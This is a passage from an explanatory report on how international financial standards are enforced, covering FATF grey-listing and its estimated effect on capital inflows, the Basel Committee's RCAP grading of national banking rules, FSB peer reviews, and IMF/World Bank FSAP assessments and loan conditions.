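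Later research ranked the kinds of information differently. Moretti (2012), in *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, studied 18 emerging economies between 1999 and 2007 and found that publishing the IMF's economic reviews had a negligible effect on spreads, while publishing reports on standards lowered them by nearly 0.3 of a percentage point. Choi and Hashimoto (2018), in *Does transparency pay?*, used daily bond prices and found that investors reacted well to news that a country had joined the IMF's data standards. Both studies support the view that investors reward openness, but they do not settle which kind of information investors reward.

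Openness is also different from compliance, since a government that publishes a critical report on its banking supervision counts as open in these studies even if it leaves the problems alone. In a survey that Glennerster and Shin cite, about 60% of internationally active banks from the Group of Seven countries used the standards reports in their investment decisions. But none of these studies shows whether lenders offer a country lower interest rates because it has adopted Basel rules.

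### How the FATF lists a country

A public list is much easier to use than a long assessment, because a bank can see at once whether a country is on it. The best-known example is the FATF's system, which some proposals for an international AI body borrow from. IOSCO has also used a list to name regulators that had not signed its information-sharing agreement.

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, the FATF's form of peer review. Assessors compare the country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and its results with 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money laundering. They visit the country and write a draft report for the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members. The plenary discusses a report for three to four hours on average and can change the text only by consensus (FATF, 2024), so one friendly government cannot soften a report by itself.

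The adopted report comes with a list of the most important actions the country should take. If the country is a member of the FATF, the FATF's president sends this list to the responsible minister. Most countries report back about three years later. Countries with fundamental weaknesses go to the International Co-operation Review Group, which can recommend publicly listing them. A country qualifies for review if, for example, it scores "low" on at least six of the 11 outcomes or gets poor marks on three of six core recommendations. These recommendations cover matters such as making terrorist financing a crime and checking who a bank's customers are.

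Countries under active review normally have a year to make progress before the group reports on them. If they have done too little, the plenary can put them on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. Each grey-listed government commits to an action plan with deadlines. The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June 2026.

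The black list is for countries with serious weaknesses, typically ones whose governments are not cooperating enough to fix them. At the end of October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting business with them. For Myanmar it asks only for enhanced checks on customers and transactions.

To leave the grey list, a country must complete its action plan, and a visiting team must confirm that the reforms are in place. The plenary then decides. Algeria and Namibia left in June 2026. Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco followed in October. Vietnam stayed on the list, and Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF had put it on notice for slow reform.

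### Why banks react

The FATF does not tell banks to leave grey-listed countries. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said that American financial institutions should consider the FATF's position when reviewing their obligations and policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The EU goes further by requiring banks to make enhanced checks on business involving countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

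These checks cost money. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a small foreign bank and spends $120,000 on checking them. If the foreign bank's country is grey-listed and the checks now cost $220,000, the New York bank loses $20,000 a year on the account and also risks a fine. It has good reason to close the account even if it believes the small bank is honest. Closing accounts to avoid these costs and risks is called de-risking.

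Governments may then change their laws to get off the list and keep their banks connected. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that listed countries brought their criminal laws on terrorist financing up to the FATF's standard faster than other countries did.

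Pressure from banks is only one possible reason listed governments comply. The FATF also gives each of them an action plan and a deadline, and other governments may press them through diplomacy. Morse's evidence on lending makes the role of banks more plausible. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) summarises that evidence as a fall of around 15–16% in bank inflows. The sample covered 2010 to 2015 and included 39 countries, ten of which had been grey-listed.

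### How much money listed countries lose

Kida and Paetzold, working at the IMF, made the most widely discussed estimate of how grey-listing affects capital inflows. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017, and their main analysis covered 81 emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been grey-listed. Capital inflows also depend on other things, such as American interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating. Different versions and combinations of these measures produced 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

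They chose among these with a machine-learning method called lasso, which looks for the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The second term penalizes complexity. A larger λ increases the penalty and pushes the coefficients of less useful variables to zero. Kida and Paetzold used lasso first to find variables that predict capital inflows and then to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression that included every variable chosen in either round. The second round matters because something that makes a country likely to be listed, such as a worsening economy, may also drive investors away. If the regression left it out, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the list.

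They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the estimated fall in inflows is $1.9 billion a quarter. Only about one in four emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

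The true effect of listing is probably smaller than the estimate, which covers the period from three quarters before the FATF's announcement to three quarters after it. Investors who left before the announcement may have expected the listing, but they may also have left for reasons the controls missed. When Kida and Paetzold included only one quarter on either side, the estimate fell to 4.8%. Only about 0.7% of their observations involved grey-listing, so a few unusual cases could change the estimate a lot. Some of the missing money may also have moved into informal channels, although Kida and Paetzold judged that most of the fall was real.

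Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what happened before it. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP in the quarters around a listing, or roughly $0.3–0.7 billion a quarter for the country in the example. They also tested for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This test assumes that nothing else affecting the country's inflows changes abruptly on that date. The losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

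The newer figures are a better guide to the effect of the announcement itself, though they may leave out losses from investors who acted early. Even so, Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the lost inflows after leaving the list. They suggest that banks can end a relationship with a foreign bank more easily than they can rebuild it.

Data on payments also suggest that listing reduces inflows. Kida and Paetzold cite a 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Some earlier studies of capital flows, including one of 38 tax havens, found little or no effect. Overall, some loss of inflows is likely, but estimates of its size depend heavily on the method and the countries sampled.

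The threat is also weaker against countries that have little to lose. International sanctions already cut Iran and North Korea off from most foreign banks, so further warnings harm them less than they would harm a country whose companies rely on foreign loans.

### Poor countries on the lists

Critics object that the FATF's lists fall most heavily on poor countries with little say in its decisions. The grey list of February 2021, which Kida and Paetzold reproduce, contained 19 jurisdictions, none of them FATF members and six of them on the United Nations' list of least developed countries. Least developed countries made up just under a quarter of the jurisdictions committed to the FATF's standards, so they were somewhat overrepresented on the grey list, although six is too few to prove much. Their laws and supervision may also have been weaker. The FATF later listed two of its own members,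 Türkiye and South Africa.

Poor countries may suffer more even when the FATF applies the same standard to everyone. They have fewer officials to write laws and train investigators, and their banks are less profitable customers for large foreign banks. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite evidence that grey-listing is associated with less development aid and less lending from international institutions.

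The FATF (2024) responded by changing the criteria for active review. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries with financial assets above $10 billion, up from $5 billion. It will give priority to a least developed country only if it finds that the country poses a significant risk. Even then, the country may have two years to make progress instead of one. The FATF expected that these changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

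The new criteria spare some countries that can least afford the cost and direct attention to places where more dirty money could pass through. But a small country may now stay off the list with weaker controls than a larger country that is on it, so a bank would be mistaken to treat every unlisted country as safe.

The FATF has done less to change who decides which jurisdictions are listed. It reports that in June 2026 it launched a group in which the heads of its regional sister bodies advise on strategy, and that Jamaica and Nigeria took part in the plenary as guests. Most of the jurisdictions it can list still have no vote on those decisions.

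### Blanket refusals by banks

De-risking can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A family that depends on money from a relative abroad may have to pay more to receive it, and an honest exporter may lose its bank. The FATF replies that it does not ask for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries, and that its standards require banks to judge the risk of each customer instead of cutting off whole groups. In June 2026 it also changed its rules on terrorism sanctions so that they do not block money and goods for humanitarian aid and basic needs.

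These replies describe how banks should behave, but the New York bank in the earlier example still loses money if it follows the advice. It pays for the extra checks, while most of the benefit from keeping the account goes to people in the listed country. The FATF could reduce the harm by making the checks cheaper or persuading national regulators to be more lenient about honest mistakes.

The FATF's aims also conflict. Governments fear the grey list partly because banks overreact to it. If banks examined each customer carefully and kept the safe ones, honest people would suffer less, but a listed government would have less reason to act quickly.

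### Laws without convictions

A government can pass the laws the FATF wants but do little to enforce them. For example, it may create a financial intelligence unit without giving it enough trained staff to investigate suspicious payments. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they pay real economic costs. Morse's finding about faster legislation is consistent with this argument, because a new law on terrorist financing may never lead to a conviction.

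The FATF addresses this through the outcome ratings in its evaluations, which carry more weight in the round that began in 2024. Under the FATF (2022) procedures, as amended in June 2026, countries now have three years to correct the main problems. Those that fail to do so automatically face further measures, which can include a public statement of concern. The FATF also plans to evaluate each country every six years, which would leave less time for enforcement to lapse unnoticed.

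Rating a country's outcomes is a better test than checking its laws, but it has weaknesses too. A country with few convictions may have little money laundering or may be bad at catching it, and assessors have to work out which. Governments also know roughly when the assessors will arrive and can prepare a good set of cases. The studies of capital flows cannot show whether grey-listing reduces money laundering, because they measure how much money stopped coming in, not how much of it was criminal. Lagarda and Verastegui make the same distinction and do not treat their results as evidence that it does.

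## Peer review of national banking rules

The Basel Committee's members examine one another's banking rules in detail, while investors and foreign banks judge them mostly from outside. In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which officials from some members compare another member's regulations with the Basel standards and give them a public grade. An RCAP assessment leads only to a published report, whereas the FATF's peer reviews can lead to a listing that deters banks.

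The programme also tracks how far members have got in adopting each standard. Members report their own progress, and the Committee publishes what they report. The assessments check whether the rules a member has adopted match what it agreed to, which is harder to determine.

### How an assessment works

Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), an assessment takes about a year. The country's regulators first compare their rules with the Basel text and submit this self-assessment six to eight months before the planned publication date.

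The Committee's Secretary General picks a team leader, usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank. The Committee's staff consult the leader and choose the other assessors from regulators and supervisors independent of the country under review. A team assessing the rules on risk-weighted assets typically has six assessors besides the leader. For the simpler leverage ratio, one team of four can cover several countries at once.

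The team leader and the country then agree on the timetable, the standards to be covered and a sample of banks. The sampled banks should normally hold at least 60% of the assets, including off-balance-sheet commitments, of all the country's banks subject to the standard. The assessors use these banks' figures to work out how much each fault affects reported ratios. A sample without the banks that gain most from a lax rule would make the rule look harmless, so the Committee's staff may recommend changes to the sample.

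Two assessors cover each part of the standard. One checks the domestic rules line by line and marks everything that does not clearly comply. The other reviews the marked items and removes those that are worded differently but have the same practical result. The substance of the Basel text must appear somewhere in the rules that bind a country's banks, but the wording can differ. A supervisor's circular that is not formally law can count if banks treat it as binding and courts would probably uphold it, but advice that banks are free to ignore does not.

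The team sends the country's regulators a list of possible deviations from the Committee's standard and asks for explanations and data. It may visit the country, and it may talk to banks without their regulators present. The report includes any reasons the regulators give for departing from the standard, but a good reason does not improve the grade.

The assessors then draft a report with a grade for each component of the standard and one overall grade. The regulators comment on the draft, but the Committee tells assessors not to negotiate over it. A separate review team, typically of three or four people, checks whether the grades fit the evidence and earlier assessments. One of the Committee's policy groups also receives the draft, without the grades.

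The whole Committee approves the report by consensus. The country under review may speak at the meeting but has no part in the decision. If the other members do not all agree, the report records the minority view in a footnote. The Committee publishes the report with the country's response.

### Measuring a deviation

Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 under the Basel rules, so its capital ratio is 10%. Its government gives small-business loans a lower risk weight than Basel allows, which cuts the bank's risk-weighted assets to 95. The bank now reports a ratio of 10.5% without being any safer. The assessors would estimate this effect, about half a percentage point here, for the banks in the sample and then add the effects of the other deviations.

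If the same government is stricter than Basel on mortgages, and this adds 5 to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total returns to 100, the same as under Basel's rules. The assessors still count the small-business deviation in full, even though this particular bank holds as much capital as it should, because stricter rules in one area do not offset a fault in another. If offsetting were allowed, a government could make lending to favoured borrowers artificially cheap and make up for it with strict rules on business its banks hardly do.

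The output floor makes the arithmetic harder, because deviations that have no effect separately can have one together. Take a bank whose own model gives risk-weighted assets of 75. Under Basel's standard method the figure would be 108, but two lax domestic rules each take 6 off, leaving 96. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure:

| | Standard result | Floor (72.5%) | Bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
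| Domestic rules as they stand | 96 | 69.6 | 75 |
| One deviation removed | 102 | 73.95 | 75 |
| Both deviations removed | 108 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

Removing either deviation alone changes nothing, so a team that tested them one at a time would conclude that both were harmless. But together they reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets by 3.3. For the overall grade, the assessors must therefore calculate the effect of removing all deviations at once.

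Some faults cannot be quantified, such as weak rules on how a bank supervises its own internal models or on what it must tell investors. For these, assessors use judgement, considering how many banks the fault affects and how far it undermines confidence in their figures. Assessors also consider whether a deviation that is harmless now has a reasonable chance of mattering within three years. For example, a generous risk weight for a type of loan that hardly any bank makes today could become important if the market grew.

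The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional Assessments Handbook* contains no numerical threshold for judging how serious a deviation is. Its March 2016 edition allowed for thresholds but described them as guidelines, which assessors could depart from in exceptional cases. Nobody can therefore say in advance whether a deviation of half a percentage point will count as minor or serious. A published threshold would make the grades easier to check, but governments could then design deviations to fall just below it.

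### From deviations to grades

The assessors use four grades, based on the combined effect of all the deviations on financial stability or on fair competition between countries' banks.

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or very unlikely to have any |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

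The team first gives each component a preliminary grade based on the deviations it can measure. It then considers those it cannot measure, which may lower the grade but never raise it. It sets the overall grade in the same way, then checks that this is no more than one step above the worst component grade. A country with one non-compliant component should therefore get no better than partially non-compliant overall.

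This last rule has weakened. It was firm in 2016, but by June 2022 the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional Assessments Handbook* called it a "soft expectation", and it still is one. The definition of the top grade, "compliant", has also changed. In the 2022 edition, a compliant country had to satisfy all the minimum provisions and have no material differences from the standard. Now a country can fail to satisfy some provisions and still be compliant if the assessors judge that the deviations have no effect.

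Both changes can be defended as putting substance ahead of form, since a missing clause that affects no bank is a poor reason to mark a country down. But the changes also make the grade depend more on the assessors' opinion, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell a fair grade from a generous one.

The Basel Committee (2025) renamed the third grade in October 2025 to make the order of the grades clearer. The old name, "materially non-compliant", caused confusion because it can easily sound worse than "non-compliant". The new name also sounds milder, although a country still gets this grade only if its deviations have a significant effect.

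### Correcting the rules before the cut-off date

The most useful part of the process may be the cut-off date, which falls two and a half to three months before publication. The assessors take into account any rule the country has made final by then, but not drafts or promises. Banks may get a short time to adjust to a final rule, in principle up to six months.

The country's regulators see the list of likely deviations and the draft grades before the cut-off date. If one component is heading for a poor grade, they can amend the rule in time to get a better grade. If they amend it after the cut-off, the published findings do not change, and they must ask for a new grade. The deadline also gives regulators an argument at home against banks or ministries that would prefer to leave the rule alone.

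In the latest round, South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service explained its position to the assessors and quickly amended its detailed regulations where they found something to fix, according to *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean edition of HuffPost. Korea then received the top grade. The Committee lists such corrections in an annex to each country's report. The annex is often a better guide than the grade to what the review achieved, because a country that rewrote several rules in the last three months can receive the same grade as one that was compliant from the start.

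The deadline works best where the regulator controls the rule. The Korean supervisor could amend its own detailed regulations, but in the European Union much of the Basel text is in legislation, which the Parliament and the Council cannot change in a few weeks. A country can ask for more time, and the team leader may recommend an extension if the amendment would be binding and would materially improve the rules. The extension is normally limited to three months, which is still too short for most legislatures.

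### The European Union and the United States in 2014

The best-known poor grade went to the EU in December 2014, when the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) rated its capital rules materially non-compliant overall, the second-lowest grade. Of the 14 components assessed, eight were compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant.

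The non-compliant component concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. If a bank's counterparty becomes more likely to default, the contract is worth less to the bank even before any payment is missed. Banks lost heavily in this way during the financial crisis, and Basel III made them hold capital against such losses. The EU exempted certain derivatives. A European company using derivatives to protect itself against exchange-rate changes could therefore get a lower price from its bank, because the bank needed less capital.

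The materially non-compliant component was the approach that lets banks use internal models for credit risk. The assessors objected mainly to how the EU treated loans to smaller businesses, other companies and governments. They welcomed steps the EU had already taken, including limiting over time the use of standard risk weights for loans to central governments.

Overall grades depend on the size of the faults, not on how many components are free of them. Twelve of the EU's 14 components had received one of the two best grades, so an average would have put it much higher. Under the rule in the 2016 handbook, a jurisdiction with one non-compliant component could not have received a better overall grade than the EU did.

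The United States was assessed in the same month and rated largely compliant, one step higher. Both jurisdictions then reported on their own follow-up each March from 2016 to 2019, according to the Basel Committee's list of assessments. Outside officials did a follow-up assessment of Japan's capital rules in December 2016, but the list contains none for the capital rules of the EU or the United States.

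When the EU revised its capital law in 2024, it kept its worst fault, the exemption for derivatives, along with a discount on capital for loans to smaller businesses. European legislators had chosen both deliberately, to keep finance cheap for companies, and they learned nothing new from a bad grade. Peer review seems better at correcting mistakes and technical gaps than at reversing a legislature's deliberate choices. The EU is only one case, but an important one, because a large jurisdiction can ignore a poor grade more safely than a small one whose banks need to be welcome abroad.

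### Recent grades and the timetable to 2030

The Committee assessed every member's capital rules between 2012 and 2016. It then assessed two sets of rules on whether banks hold enough cash and stable funding, and another that limits how much a bank may lend to a single borrower or group. The United Kingdom was the last member assessed in that round. In December 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) found it largely compliant on both stable funding and large loans.

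The current round covers the leverage ratio, which must be at least 3%, and the Basel III changes to risk-weighted assets. The first leverage ratio reports came out in October 2026, for Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Korea was compliant in every area assessed and received a better grade than Canada or the United Kingdom. Reviewers therefore give some rich countries with old and respected supervisors less than the top grade, even on a fairly simple rule.

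The rules on risk-weighted assets are much more complicated, and the Committee will take until 2030 to assess them. The table gives the planned publication dates for some of its members.

| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Q2 2028 | Q4 2026 |
| Japan, Korea | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 |
| Australia, Canada, United Kingdom | Q4 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| European Union, United States | Q2 2027 | Q2 2029 |
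| China | Q2 2027 | Q4 2029 |
| Argentina, Brazil, India | Q4 2027 | Q4 2029 |
| South Africa, Türkiye | Q4 2027 | Q2 2030 |

The Committee agreed on most of these changes to risk-weighted assets in December 2017, and they were due to take effect in January 2023. It will publish its grades for the EU and the United States more than eleven years after the agreement and six years after the due date. Peer reviewers cannot assess a rule before it exists, so a member that adopts late also delays its own assessment. Russia does not appear in the timetable and has not updated its report on adoption since September 2021.

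To discourage delay, the Committee automatically gives the lowest grade to any member that has not published final rules for every component by 1 January 2028. This could affect the United States, whose latest proposal dates from 2026. Once a member publishes its final rules, whatever they contain, the Committee replaces the grade with "to be determined" until the full assessment is complete. The automatic grade therefore puts pressure on a government to finish its rules, but not to make them strict.

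### What the grades leave out

RCAP grades cover a country's rules, not how banks or supervisors apply them. A country could therefore receive the top grade even if its supervisor let a bank with a true capital ratio of 3.2% report 8%, as in the earlier example. The IMF and the World Bank are mainly responsible for checking how well supervisors do their work.

According to its *RCAP* page, the Basel Committee uses separate thematic assessments to check whether individual banks calculate their ratios consistently across countries. Assessments of risk-weighted assets must wait until members have fully implemented the Basel III changes. Until then, the grades show only whether two countries have similar rules, and banks with similar loans may still report different ratios under those rules.

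A member that gets a poor grade faces no penalty. The Committee does not fine it, suspend it or tell other countries to keep its banks out. A member must report on its follow-up only if it changes its rules, so a government that does not fix a fault has nothing to report until the next assessment, which would normally look at the fault again.

Others could attach consequences to the grades. A host supervisor could consider them when a foreign bank applies for a branch, and investors could ask for a higher return from banks in a country with lax rules. Opposition legislators, or a regulator who already wanted a stricter rule, can also use a grade to make their case. Korea's supervisor announced its top grade to the press, which suggests that regulators value a good result. Regulators would probably amend a technical rule out of pride, but pride did not outweigh the interests behind the EU's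 exemption.

### Whether reviewers go easy on one another

Every member of the Committee provides reviewers and will itself be reviewed. An official who is severe about another country's rules this year may find that country's officials on the team that assesses his own next year. One might therefore suspect that all reviewers are lenient and expect the same in return.

But reviewers also have a reason to be strict. If they do a foreign colleague a favour by overlooking a deviation, banks in their own country can lose business to banks under laxer rules. The same worry lay behind the Basel Accord.

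The Committee's staff choose the assessors, so the country under review cannot pick sympathetic ones. A second group of officials checks the draft, and the published report must include the reasons for its findings. Assessors must initially list a possible deviation if they are unsure about it, and must lean towards caution when the data are poor.

As a further safeguard in 2016, a board that included the Committee's chairman and Secretary General had to clear every report before the Committee saw it. The board now steps in only when someone refers a problem to it. Together with the looser rule on overall grades, this change leaves more to the judgement of the review team and to the members' final discussion, where members' wish to avoid offending one another could have more influence.

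The EU's grade in 2014 is the clearest evidence against general leniency. The EU is one of the largest banking powers, several of its governments have their own seats on the Committee, and European officials help assess other jurisdictions. If reviewers were trading favours, the EU should have been among the first to benefit. The lower grades for Britain and Canada in 2026 are further evidence against leniency.

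The many good grades are harder to interpret. They could mean that reviewers are lenient, that most members adopted the standards faithfully, or that members corrected their faults before the cut-off date. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing teams whose assessors' own countries were about to be reviewed by the country they were assessing with other teams, but the groups of assessors are small and the draft grades are confidential.

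If reviewers are lenient, they are probably lenient in judging how much a deviation matters. The laws are public, and any bank or lawyer can compare them with the Basel text, so a team that ignored an obvious deviation would risk embarrassment. The effect on banks' ratios is harder for outsiders to check, because it often depends on data that the country supplies and they see only a summary. No fixed number separates a limited effect from a significant one, so a lenient reviewer can report a deviation accurately and still call its effect limited. The list of deviations in a report therefore deserves more trust than the grade.

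### The Financial Stability Board's peer reviews

The FSB's members also review one another, but more loosely. Each thematic review covers one subject across all members. The first, in 2010, was on how financial firms pay their staff, because bonuses for short-term profits had encouraged risky lending and trading before the crisis. Each country review covers one member and usually concentrates on a few subjects.

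In both kinds of review, the reviewers describe what a country has done and recommend what it should do next, but they don't give a grade. This makes the result harder to put in a headline or compare with another country's. The lack of grades suits the FSB's subjects, many of which have no equivalent of an 8% minimum.

The FSB's reviewers can also ask how rules are applied in practice, which the Basel Committee's assessors leave aside. But in a country review, the FSB's reviewers mostly check whether the government has acted on what the IMF and the World Bank found in their own examination a few years earlier.

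## Assessments by the IMF and World Bank

The FSB's reviewers follow up on examinations made under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which staff of the IMF and the World Bank visit a country, estimate whether its banks could survive a severe shock, and judge how well its regulators do their work. Unlike the Basel Committee, the IMF and the World Bank can also lend the country money.

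The two institutions started the programme in 1999 in response to the Asian financial crisis. Thailand let its currency fall in July 1997, and within months Indonesia and South Korea needed IMF loans as well. The IMF had mostly monitored government budgets, which were in fair order. The problems were with banks and companies that had heavy short-term foreign debts, and with supervisors who had let banks lend too freely to well-connected customers. The Basel Committee had published the first version of its core principles for banking supervision in September 1997, so assessors already had a standard to judge by.

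The IMF assesses the financial sectors of rich countries alone. In developing and emerging economies, the World Bank joins in and also examines what the financial sector needs to grow. By 2021, 157 IMF members had completed the programme, many of them more than once, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*.

### Who has to take part

Any IMF member can ask for an assessment, and until 2010 no member had to accept one. In September of that year the IMF's Executive Board required 25 jurisdictions to undergo a financial stability assessment every five years. Together they accounted for almost 90% of the global financial system, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 10/357*. The Board extended the list to 29 in 2013, giving more weight to the links through which one country's trouble spreads to others, and to 47 in 2021. About two-thirds of these face an assessment every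 five years, and the other 15, many of them emerging economies, every ten. (The IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* puts the five-year group at 33, which would make 48. The FSB's *Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program* counts 32.)

The obligation covers only the stability assessment, which looks at the main risks, the policies for containing them and the government's ability to manage a crisis. A country on the list can still decline to have its supervision graded against international standards. The United States had a stability assessment in 2020, but its latest detailed assessments against the banking, insurance and securities standards date from 2015, according to the FSB's table.

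Assessments can also be far apart. Greece had an assessment in 2006 and, according to the IMF's *Greece* (2026), did not have another for twenty years, during which a sovereign debt crisis wrecked its banks. The IMF (2026) publishes a list of members whose regular economic review or mandatory assessment is more than 18 months late, which may cause them some embarrassment.

### From evidence to a grade

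The country's regulators first assess themselves and answer questionnaires. The assessors then visit for about two weeks, or make two visits for a first assessment. A typical IMF team has a chief and at least four or five other members, with one or two assessors for each standard. They interview supervisors, banks and trade associations, and may see a sample of the supervisor's inspection reports. These reports are better evidence than statutes because they can show whether inspectors acted on the problems they found.

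Each core principle has a set of essential criteria. The assessors describe the law and practice on each criterion and then give the principle one of four grades. IOSCO's principles for securities regulators have a similar scale.

| Grade on a core principle | What it means | Nearest IOSCO grade |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria without significant deficiencies | Fully implemented |
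| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings, which the supervisor seems able and willing to correct | Broadly implemented |
| Materially non-compliant | Severe shortcomings, or evidence that supervision has not worked despite formal rules | Partly implemented |
| Non-compliant | No substantive implementation, or plainly ineffective supervision | Not implemented |

One principle, for example, covers a bank's transactions with related parties, such as its directors, its main shareholders and their families. A bank may lend to these people on soft terms because they control it. Under the principle, supervisors should require banks to deal with them on market terms and to control such lending. Assessors check whom the law counts as a related party, whether the bank's board approves large loans without the interested person taking part, and whether the supervisor verifies the figures.

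Suppose two countries have the same law, which covers directors and large shareholders but omits companies that their relatives own. In the first country, inspectors ask about those companies anyway and make banks treat them as related, so the gap is a minor shortcoming and "largely compliant" would be a reasonable grade. In the second, the files show that a bank lent 40% of its capital to the chairman's brother and no inspector noticed. This is evidence that supervision failed and points to "materially non-compliant". The assessors would advise both countries to widen the legal definition, and the second to change how it inspects banks too.

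In 2025, the IMF recommended that Canada revise the related-party rules in its Bank Act to bring them closer to the core principles. It also recommended giving the banking supervisor, OSFI, more operational independence and control of its own budget, although it judged the financial system strong and well regulated. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *IMF Publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada*, objects that Canada need not change its rules just to match an international text, and that greater independence for OSFI is not feasible in a parliamentary democracy. The first objection is fair if Canadian supervisors already catch abusive loans. The second is weaker, since Canada already lets its central bank run monetary policy at arm's length from ministers.

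Many assessments are narrower than a full grading. The IMF planned to assess Oman's supervision of conventional banks against all the core principles, according to its *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*. But in Austria it looked only at the supervision of smaller banks and relied on its 2025 assessment of the euro area for the rest, according to its *Austria Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note on Selected Issues in Banking* (2026).

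### Publicity, expert help and loans

FSAP recommendations are only advice. A government may follow them because the findings become public, because the IMF offers to help carry them out, or because it needs an IMF loan.

Findings about any country can be published, but only if its government agrees. At the end of their last visit, the assessors leave the authorities a confidential summary of their findings and recommendations. They then write a stability report for the IMF's Executive Board. The government does not see this report in draft and can correct only points of fact. The IMF presumes that the government will allow publication of the report, but the government may refuse. Governments can also withhold the detailed assessments, and those with poor grades have the most reason to do so, so the published assessments probably make supervision around the world look better than it is. The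 research on borrowing costs described earlier does not settle how much investors care about the standards reports in particular.

IMF staff who regularly review a country's economy must also tell the Board what the government has done about earlier FSAP recommendations. Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA (2026), announced that the IMF had noted its progress on the 2024 recommendations, including a new framework for handling crises. Saudi Arabia does not depend on IMF loans, so some governments evidently act on the advice even without that dependence. But a central bank will naturally publicise the recommendations it has followed.

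Expert help matters most to governments that want better supervision but lack the staff. A multi-donor fund pays for a diagnostic review of a poorer country's oversight, then for a plan of training and other assistance. Follow-up projects depend on what the authorities ask for and can absorb, according to the IMF's *The Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF)*. Such help can solve a shortage of skill, but a government that prefers weak supervision will not request it, and rich countries have their own experts.

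Loan conditions are the only strong form of pressure. The IMF may require some reforms before it approves a loan, and it usually pays later instalments after reviewing the borrower's progress. In these reviews, it checks numerical targets and "structural benchmarks", which are reforms such as passing a banking law by a given month. In September 2026, for example, the IMF (2026) completed the fourth review of a 40-month loan to Liberia.

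In November 1997, South Korea's parliament failed to pass bills that would have put the supervision of banks, insurers and securities firms under one authority. The reform then became part of the country's IMF programme, parliament passed it before the end of December, and the new commission opened in April 1998. By Chey's account, Korean banks also began to comply with the Basel Accord in substance at this time. The IMF programme gave Korean officials who already wanted the reform a deadline that their opponents could not easily ignore.

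The IMF's pressure on a borrower weakens as it pays out the loan. In April 2025 the IMF approved $20 billion for Argentina and paid $12 billion of it at once. Argentina's foreign currency reserves then fell short of the programme's target, but in July the IMF still released about $2 billion more, after the government took corrective measures. This target did not concern bank supervision, but the IMF would face the same difficulty with a banking reform. According to the ONBC, the office that represents the Nordic and Baltic countries at the IMF, those countries supported the loan reluctantly, partly because so much of the money came early. They want the IMF to tie payments more closely to reforms, so that borrowers have a reason to continue reforming.

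A large economy can be subject to these conditions if it needs the money. Argentina belongs to both the G20 and the Basel Committee, and at the end of 2025 it was the IMF's largest borrower, ahead of Ukraine and Pakistan. The United States is unlikely to need an IMF loan, because it owes its debts in dollars, which it issues itself, and investors around the world lend to it readily. It is also the IMF's largest shareholder, with enough votes to block the most important decisions. The IMF cannot withhold an instalment from a government that has not asked for a loan, so China, Japan and Germany can also ignore this pressure.

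It is often hard to tell whether assessments or loan conditions led a country to reform. In Moldova, a fraud at three banks in 2014 cost about an eighth of a year's national output. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova* (2026) reports notable improvements in bank oversight since then. Moldova requested this assessment, but after the fraud it had also borrowed from the IMF under programmes that required banking reforms.

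### Ireland, Iceland and the United States before the 2008 crisis

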